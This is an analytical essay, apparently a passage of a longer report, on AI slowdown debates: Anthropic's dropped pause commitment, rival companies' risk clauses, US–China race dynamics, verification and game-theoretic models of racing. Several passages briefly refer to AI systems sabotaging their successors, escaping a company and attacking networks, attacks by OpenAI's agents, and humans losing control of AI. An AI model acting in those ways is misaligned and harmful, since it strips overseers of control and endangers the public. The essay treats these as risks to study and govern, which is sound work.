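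Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said this would give the company time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no specific incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

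In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. A voluntary delay can reduce risk as much as a promised one, but competitors and governments can't rely on it because Anthropic can decide not to delay next time.

### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. The old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. But the public faces the combined risk from all developers. In Anthropic's account, if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but looks likely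 enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky's case, as Williams and Freund summarise it, is more practical. Putting the ASL-3 protections in place took a lot of effort, and he thinks no one can currently meet the highest security standards, such as RAND Level 5. He doesn't expect sufficient regulation soon. Another justification for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

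Some evidence suggests that this was a real problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the old policy's next research threshold, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It also said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Version 3.0 then removed both the threshold and the obligation. A sceptic could say Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to apply, though Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting to cross the threshold.

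The argument from collective action is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a frontier model, and two companies have equally good ones. If only one spends heavily on protecting its weights, the spies will steal from the other. The first company's security does little for the public until the second improves too, so it makes some sense to treat this level of security as a shared standard.

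Misalignment is different because the danger comes from the company's own model. If that model might sabotage its successors, fixing it removes that danger even if competitors' models remain unsafe. Anthropic can still argue that the delay would reduce its influence, but not that the safeguard is useless unless competitors adopt it too.

A company that paused for two years would probably lose its place at the frontier, but one that paused for six weeks might not. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the November delay. One day's trading is weak evidence about the long-term effects of a delay, but Anthropic could have replaced its open-ended promise with a promise of a short pause, and it chose not to.

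### Objections, and reasons for approval

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have sent a credible warning, because Anthropic would have been giving up revenue over the danger of its own models, and they think this could have pushed others to address the collective action problem. A report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is unacceptably high, and then releases the model anyway, wouldn't have the same effect.

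This is a good reply to the claim that a lone pause achieves nothing. Anthropic's argument assumes that competitors and governments would carry on as before, but news of a pause might change what they do. Nobody knows how much, because no leading company had paused for this reason when Anthropic dropped the promise. Williams and Freund themselves give the objection limited weight. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception meant it had never been fully committed.

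They also worried that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might now copy its retreat without adding the new reporting that Anthropic offered in exchange. Their third objection was that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, if competition prevents companies from being careful enough and voluntary promises can't solve that, Anthropic should be pushing harder for binding rules on everyone. They thought it was doing less than its argument implied, though they allowed for the difficult political climate. In November, Amodei did propose legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

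They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what its competitors did. For example, it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have been very burdensome.

Williams and Freund argue in the policy's favour by comparing it with the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer a company that admits what it won't do. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. These cover some models that the company uses internally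 but hasn't released, and explain why it decided to go ahead.

Their remaining concern was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. METR's review of the August report suggests that outside review is both workable and needed. METR could disagree with Anthropic in public, and Zinner reports that METR thought the public version of the report understated how much AI progress had sped up. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models, and the November decision that Anthropic had met the threshold rests partly on expectations about such models. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster.

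### Other companies' clauses

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). Critics of the updated framework included Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

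OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would meet four conditions before and while using the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one respect, because Anthropic hadn't promised to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor it was reacting to. Both start from a high level of safeguards and allow the company to lower them.

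OpenAI has been working on a replacement for the framework. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to cross that threshold. At the end of the month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

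The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them, and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic made a similar division a year later. The framework doesn't specify how many other developers would have to act, or what Google DeepMind would do if only some did.

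Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, includes the comparison with competitors in its definition of danger. Its most serious category is for models that would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. If a competitor's model already provides the same help, Meta's model arguably doesn't uniquely enable the scenario and could stay below the threshold. Meta might then never need an exception.

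### Absolute and marginal risk

These clauses all rely to some extent on marginal risk, the risk that a company's model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model poses, regardless of what competitors sell. A model that can help people make a biological weapon poses a large absolute risk, but its marginal risk may be close to zero if five equally helpful models are already on the market.

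Marginal risk is often the right measure for deciding whether one release will do harm. But problems arise when several companies use it at once, because each company's releases become part of the others' baseline.

Suppose companies A and B each offer one model, and anyone who wants to build a weapon will use whichever model helps more. At first both models are equally dangerous, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year. Under their rules, neither company will release a model that raises this risk more than half a percentage point above what the other's model already poses.

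A replaces its model with a more capable one, and the risk rises to 2.5%. B compares its next model with A's new one, so B's risk can go up to 3%. A follows with 3.5%, and B with 4%. After four releases each, the risk has reached 6%, three times the original level, and neither company has broken its rule. If each had instead promised never to release a model posing more than a 3% risk, A would have had to stop before its second release.

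By the end, A's model poses a risk of 5.5% and B's poses 6%. If A withdrew its model, the total risk wouldn't change, because attackers would use B's, and if B withdrew instead, the total would fall by only half a percentage point. Each company can truthfully say that almost all the risk would remain if it alone withdrew. But they created the risk together, and they could cut it by two-thirds if both went back to their original models.

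OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would prevent this climb if both companies made the same promise and could measure each other's safeguards accurately. But suppose each overestimates the risk from the other's model by one percentage point and aims for half a point below its estimate. A thinks B's 2% model poses a 3% risk, so it releases one at 2.5%. B estimates that model's risk at 3.5% and releases one at 3%. The risk rises exactly as before, though each company believes its own model is safer than the one it responded to.

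One remedy is to measure risk against a baseline that competitors can't change. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends capping the absolute increase in risk compared with a world without AI. Its example is "a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI". Under such a limit, a competitor's reckless release doesn't allow other companies to be reckless too. However, a company may have to withhold a model even when a more dangerous one is already available and withholding it protects almost nobody. Anthropic made a similar complaint about its own old policy.

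Anthropic now tries to consider both measures. It has to disclose in its risk reports when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the absolute risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning is a major factor in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board. In the example above, rules like these would have required A and B to publish the rising total as they went, but not to stop.

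## The case that competition with China sets the pace

Even if every American developer kept to an agreement to slow down, Chinese developers could continue at the same pace. Many US officials, and some people in the industry, think this is a decisive reason not to slow down. They expect China to build advanced AI whatever American companies do, so they think a slowdown would mainly cause the United States to lose its lead.

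The Trump administration has taken roughly this view since 2025, when it published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes several officials who agree. Vice President JD Vance feared that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

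Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still make a good version of this argument. Suppose American companies slow down for a year to make their models safer, and in that year China builds the same models with less care. The world then faces the danger on the original date. The United States also has weaker models to defend itself with, and less influence over any later agreement. If AI is by then speeding up its own development, the lead might be very hard to win back.

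David Sacks chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. When the heads of the leading American developers called for a slower pace on September 12, he was among those who warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He told the two companies that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He saw no need to suspend antitrust law for such an agreement, or to replace product liability with a government approval process.

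These replies don't fit together very well. If a slowdown would give China the lead, Sacks should want the companies to keep going. And if two American companies can prevent superintelligence by agreeing not to build it, China can't be close to building it on its own. He may have doubted that the companies would slow down, and wanted to stop them from getting new regulation in return for offering to.

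Companies have used competition with China to ask for different things. In its proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI argued that some rules, such as those on copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in the race (cited in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Anthropic has used the same competition to ask for more government action, urging tighter export controls in July 2026 (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Whether competition with China is a good reason to reject a particular rule depends on how much delay the rule would cause and how large the US lead is, since a three-week safety test, for example, would take up little of a nine-month lead.

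### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei accepts much of the case against China. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided disaster, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

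Unlike officials who oppose any slowdown, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, but that going further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He treats the lead as time that American developers can use to make their models safer, which is also why he wants to protect it. In November, he again called for the United States to keep its export controls while working with China on safety.

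Suppose the United States leads China by nine months, meaning that China would need nine months at its normal speed to reach the present American level, and that both countries normally move at the same speed. If American developers drop to half speed and China doesn't slow down, China gains half a month of progress every month, and the lead lasts 18 months. If China also slows, to three-quarters speed, it gains a quarter of a month every month, and the lead lasts 36 months. In general, a lead of *G* months lasts *G* / (*b* − *a*) months, where *a* is the leader's speed and *b* the rival's, as fractions of normal speed.

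The delay is how much later the leader reaches its new level than it would have at full speed.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Lead lasts | Delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | Full | 18 months | 9 months |
| Three-quarters | Full | 36 months | 9 months |
| One-half | Three-quarters | 36 months | 18 months |
| One-half | One-half | Indefinitely | No fixed limit |

A developer that is nine months ahead can delay by up to nine months in total, whether it slows a lot or a little, before a rival going at full speed catches up. Amodei has this limit in mind. He hopes for an extra year or two, but with that lead, American companies couldn't take even one year without falling behind, unless China slowed down too.

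China might slow down without agreeing to anything, if its developers depend on American work. Suppose half of China's progress comes from its own research and half from learning what American developers have done. If the Americans drop to half speed, the half that depends on them slows by half too, and China's speed falls to three-quarters. The American lead then lasts 36 months instead of 18, and over that time the slowdown delays American progress by 18 months. If only a quarter of China's progress depended on the Americans, the delay would still be a year.

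There is some evidence of this dependence. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. In its July appeal, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were closing the gap rapidly through unauthorised distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger ones without permission. If Anthropic is right about how China is catching up, slower progress in American models should also slow Chinese ones.

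But the effect might take a while to appear. A rival nine months behind could keep up its speed by learning from the leader's existing work until it had nearly caught up. So dependence does less to protect the lead than the calculation suggests, and more to stop China from overtaking the Americans, because it would then have nothing left to copy. China might still overtake them if Arbel and Tokson are right that o1 shifted the competition from computing power towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate for themselves.

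### How large the lead is

The usual way to estimate the lead is to measure the time between an American model first reaching some score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. The four months between o1 and R1 are one such estimate, but it covers a single technique and is from almost two years ago. If the lead in AI generally were still four months, American companies would have room for less than half the delay in the nine-month example.

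Comparing the dates when American and Chinese models reached the same level shows how far behind China was, but catching up could take a different amount of time. Suppose a Chinese model today matches an American one from six months ago, and American developers have worked at double their old pace since then. They have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, and China will need a year to make the same progress unless it speeds up too. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. The American lead may therefore have grown even if Chinese releases follow American ones as closely as before. Tests of released models also leave out the models each country's developers use internally, where the lead matters most for a slowdown.

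The question of who is ahead looks different when measured by computing power. In its policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in compute substantial and says the main task is not to squander it. Bauschard reports that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China by available estimates, although sources define a data centre differently. The count is also a crude measure of computing power, since one large site can hold more chips than many small ones. But the advantage seems large, and it should make it harder for China to catch up when progress depends on scale.

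Amodei still worries about China. In January he called it the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI capabilities, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Bauschard objects that people who talk about a lead rarely say what it's a lead in. An American company could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI running in more of its factories and vehicles. If the fear is AI-driven drones, it matters who can build the drones, and a few months' lead on a benchmark might make little difference. This is a fair criticism of treating any Chinese lead as a military disaster, but it is less convincing for hacking, where a better model can be useful soon after training, without new factories.

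### Whether China is in the same race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as letting the goal of reaching it first drive most of one's decisions about AI, so a country can develop AI quickly without racing. They did not think such a race was under way in 2025. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

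China's motives don't affect the calculations above. If its companies are going as fast as they can to win customers, they will close the gap just as quickly as if the government had ordered them to. Motives matter much more in negotiations, because a government that mainly wants AI in its factories gives up less by agreeing not to build superintelligence than one that expects superintelligence to determine who runs the world.

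China's public response to the September calls for a slowdown was hostile, and its foreign ministry described Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to American attempts to contain its economy. He thinks the position could change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That seems plausible, since American companies changed their minds for similar reasons, but in September Berkowitz saw nobody in China having such second thoughts.

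Less than two weeks after the ministry's remark, Xi Jinping discussed AI risks with Donald Trump in Washington. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Trump, by contrast, had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's remark doesn't commit China to slowing down, but it makes it harder to assume that China would reject every limit.

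### What the two governments agreed

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two agreements on AI from Xi's state visit of September 23 to 25, 2026. The countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither agreement limits how quickly either country can develop AI.

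Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted cooperation to reduce risks and misunderstandings while the countries continued to compete.

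If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese networks, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But a day before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also relies on each country to report its own accidents, so neither can use it to find out whether the other is secretly training a larger model.

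### Arguments against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start by granting most of what supporters of racing believe. They identify four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that some other country is racing or will race. On these assumptions, the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

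The first two columns of numbers below are theirs and show how good each outcome is for the United States. They say only the order of the numbers matters. The last column adds the possibility that a country endangers itself by racing even if nobody races against it.

| Outcome | Racing view | A mutual race is more dangerous | Racing alone is dangerous too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
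| Only the United States races | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 for several reasons. Solving alignment would remove only one of the catastrophic risks they list, which also include misuse of a perfectly obedient AI and a preventive war by a country that fears falling behind. Societies also need time to pass laws and adapt, and better AI can't speed up all of that. Safety research is much less useful if nobody can act on it, as when a test shows that a model is dangerous but competition keeps the developer from stopping. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

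These are good reasons to dislike a race, but they aren't by themselves reasons for the United States to hold back. If China races, the United States still gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back, as the second column shows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain its opponent will. They acknowledge that most of the risks are present even if only the opponent races.

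The answer changes if a country's own AI is a large part of the danger. If American developers could lose control of a model they had rushed to build, winning the race might be worse than not having one. In the last column, the United States does best by holding back if China holds back and racing if China races. The dispute about racing is therefore partly about alignment. Someone who thinks the danger comes almost entirely from Chinese AI will find the first column more accurate, while someone who thinks American AI is nearly as dangerous will favor the last.

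Bauschard calls Amodei inconsistent for warning that AI could escape human control and then imagining it obeying the Chinese government. This is a bit unfair, because Amodei considers both that China might lose control of its AI and that it might keep control and use the AI for conquest. Amodei would have more trouble defending the claim that American companies are carefully preventing the alignment risks, since the attacks by OpenAI's agents were one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown.

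The critics also doubt that winning would be worth as much as supporters of racing think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that domination might require a lead of many model generations, which would be hard to get. A rival could steal the leader's model or, if desperate, sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, so any lead is likely to be temporary.

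Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines. They think AI is different because its methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. The best reply is that self-improving AI might create a lasting lead even if methods spread. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, and say that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. But competitors wouldn't necessarily catch up just because their systems had started to self-improve. If both countries go through the same acceleration and China starts nine months later, it stays nine months behind, and the difference between their models can become enormous in that time. The chance of a lasting lead also looks harder to dismiss now than when they wrote in May 2026, because Anthropic has since concluded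 that AI progress has sped up enough to meet its threshold for automated research.

If a lead could last, the race would be more dangerous as well as more valuable to win. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose, that the race could cause a war, and that humans could lose control of AI. They argue that war is a risk because AI is hard to measure. Governments can count planes and missiles, but two countries could honestly disagree about whose AI is better, and both could enter a conflict expecting to win. One of them might also fear that the other's AI would soon be able to find and destroy its nuclear submarines.

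Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that some experts are less worried. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. But a government that wrongly believed its weapons were about to become useless might still attack first. Bauschard makes a similar point about Taiwan, citing a 2025 report that warned China might act there if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A large American lead could therefore alarm China even if American officials thought it made their country safe.

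Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can help cause one, because each government takes the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent and spends more itself. They also think such talk gives companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. It's hard to know how much this happens. China would surely want advanced AI even if American officials never mentioned a race, but it might be more willing to accept limits if they didn't describe the goal as dominance.

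### Checking whether the other side has slowed down

In the last column of the payoff table, if *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average to the United States and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so the United States should hold back only if *p* is more than one-half. A promise from Beijing might not make American officials that confident, but inspections could. In the first column, racing is better by at least one point, however sure the United States is of China's restraint. Inspections could still help there, but only if each country could punish the cheating it found, for instance by going back to full speed.

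Inspectors would first need to know what a slower pace means, and Leicht points out that even the American companies haven't settled whether it means limits on models' capabilities, on computing power, or on the share of resources that goes into developing new models. For states, a limit on computing power is probably the easiest to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. Checking how a country uses its chips is harder, because a data centre used to train a new model can look from outside much like one used to answer users' questions. Better algorithms may leave no outward sign.

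Some checks, such as satellite photographs of data centres, don't need the other country's permission, though inspections inside the data centres, for example, do. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys both kinds of check for readers who favour a slowdown but may underestimate how hard it would be. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements, though each country would have to trust the AI that did the monitoring.

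The checks don't have to be perfect, because the American lead provides some protection against cheating. If both countries agree to go at half speed and China secretly continues at full speed, the United States loses half a month of its lead every month. If it discovers the cheating after six months, it has lost three months and can speed up again. A nine-month lead would have shrunk to six months, and a four-month lead to one, so the smaller the lead, the sooner inspectors have to detect cheating. A secret project that used AI to speed up its own research could gain ground much faster than this.

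China has no such protection, because it would fall further behind if the United States cheated. Even if both countries kept the agreement, the US lead would grow from nine months to 18, because China would be covering the same gap at half speed. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal.

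Another possibility is to let China slow down less than the United States. If the United States went at half speed and China at three-quarters, China would draw level after three years. In return, American developers would get 18 months of delay, twice what they could get by slowing down alone. This would suit Amodei's aim of gaining time fairly well, though he would want to know what would happen after the three years. A government that wanted dominance would have to reject the arrangement, even if China let inspectors into all its data centres.

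## The case that inevitability is a choice

Arguments for continuing to develop AI usually include a forecast that rivals in America or China will keep developing it. Some critics say this forecast helps cause the race it describes. Others think companies and politicians use it to avoid regulation. Still others think a company that believes its own warnings about AI should stop even if the forecast is correct. Someone could accept any one of these objections and reject the other two.

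### How a forecast can make itself true

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described a common assumption that technology is "a kind of inevitable path", so that trying to slow any part of it would be futile and extreme. She replied that the world builds very few of the things it could build. Nobody builds machines that are useless to their owners, and she argued that AI likely to destroy its makers is such a machine. People also hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, as with human cloning. Even without opposition, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

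The penicillin example shows that a large economic reward doesn't guarantee quick development. It is less relevant to AI, which is not neglected. Grace's more useful point is that people tend to treat any pressure, however small, as unstoppable. For example, they conclude that a law is worthless if it wouldn't prevent every dangerous project.

In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Nate Sharpe saw the race as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to be the one urging caution. Sharpe didn't think an immediate pause was feasible, and wanted people to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger one. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied that treating a moratorium as unrealistic helps to "make that more true".

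Borretti suggests that people in different jobs help to bring about superintelligence because they believe it is inevitable. An executive with this belief concludes that their company should build it first. A national security official concludes that their country has to win. A safety researcher looks for a way to make superintelligence go well, and may never consider trying to prevent it.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told TIME that many of his colleagues shared his fears. He said they stayed because "people have accepted that the whole race is happening", and they thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible (reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). This is one person's account of other people's motives, and high pay and interesting work could also have kept them there.

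### Two payoff tables

Pessimism about rivals can cause a race only if a company would hold back when it expected them to hold back too. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to race. In the table below, the first number in each pair is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

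Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. So A does at least as well by holding back as by racing if *p* is at least two-thirds.

If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. Both race, which confirms their doubts about each other. If each had put the chance at 80%, holding back would have been worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both would have held back. The technology and the companies' preferences are the same in both cases, and only their expectations differ. A forecaster who convinces both companies that a race is coming will be right, but partly responsible for the race.

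Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner can take the whole market.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, it gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Both companies race, though both would prefer that neither did. A forecast of a race would be correct, but it wouldn't cause the race, and more trust between the companies wouldn't prevent it. Preventing it would require a change in the payoffs, such as a fine for racing.

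Game theorists call the first situation a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Grace shows how the danger of AI can turn the second into the first. In her arms race, building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. She then adds a chance that any building destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10. If that chance is 50%, a player who builds alone loses 1 unit on average, so each player should hold back if the other does. But if the other player builds, a player loses 6 on average by building too and 10 by holding back, so building is better.

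With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%. In between, each player should do whatever the other does. Grace made up these numbers, and says that extinction would really be much worse relative to the cost of building. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because the game assumes that once one player builds, a second builder adds no danger. Under that assumption, fear of extinction gives a player a strong reason to halt if the other does too, but only a weak reason to halt alone.

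### Which table fits AI

Both tables predict a race when each company expects the other to race, so we can't tell which table applies just from the fact that companies are racing. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race hard even when going fast isn't good for them.

OpenAI's behaviour last summer is just as ambiguous. The company told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Nine days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported. OpenAI might have raced whatever its rivals did, or it might have been willing to slow down if it had trusted them to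 do the same.

A company's behavior once it has good evidence that its rivals have slowed would be much more informative. If it leaves chips idle or moves them to safety work, with no law or penalty forcing it to, the first table probably fits. If it speeds up to take advantage, the second probably does. Internal plans for what to do with an uncontested lead would also be good evidence.

Public statements are weaker evidence. According to the campaign group Stop The AI Race (2026), Amodei said at Davos that if coordination were possible, he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. He may well have meant it, but a company in the second table would have good reason to say the same thing, because it also prefers a joint pause to a race and would gain even more if its rivals paused and it didn't.

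The companies' own estimates of the danger support the first table. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well, but has a chance *q* of ending in a catastrophe worth −5. Its average value is then 5 − 10*q*, which is less than 4 if *q* is above 10%. If the catastrophe is worth −95, any chance above 1% is enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate isn't specific to one company racing alone, which might be less dangerous because that company would have less reason to hurry. But to prefer racing alone, a leader who shared his view would still need to be very confident that their own company would be careful.

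Matthew Barnett, replying to Sharpe, denies that the companies face a coordination problem. He argues that extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, and that faster growth and new medicines would benefit nearly everyone. So he thinks each company already takes most of the harms and benefits into account, and that the companies differ mainly in how they estimate them. If he is right, some companies would rather have everyone race than have everyone pause, and neither table describes them.

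That may be true of developers who build AI mainly for its benefits. But Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and was speaking for himself, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Barnett also overlooks that a company faces the danger from its rivals' models whether or not it builds its own, so it can think the whole race is a mistake and still see little to gain from leaving.

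Developers' better reply is that A has more than one rival. Suppose restraint works only if all of them hold back, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all hold back is 73% with three rivals and just under 66% with four, which is too low for holding back to be A's better choice in the first table.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and doubts that countries such as the United States, China, Russia and India would trust each other enough or accept inspections. Grace (2026) takes the opposite view in *An easy coordination problem?* She asks what makes coordination so difficult when four of the people supposedly trapped in the race are themselves warning of a huge and imminent risk.

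Who has to agree to a pause depends on how long it lasts. If the nearest followers are nine months behind, the leaders can stop for three months without them. A two-year pause would have to include everyone who could catch up in two years. Grace's small number is about right for a short pause. A long one needs many more participants, though still far fewer than every firm in the industry.

Forecasts can also encourage restraint. Pachocki wrote that he expects and hopes for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the companies share safety standards (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan 2026). If rivals believe him, *p* goes up. A higher *p* only helps if the first table is roughly right, which Grace and Sharpe haven't shown. Grace claims only that it is "very non-obvious" that AI is an arms race, and her models support that claim.

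### Inevitability as an argument against regulation

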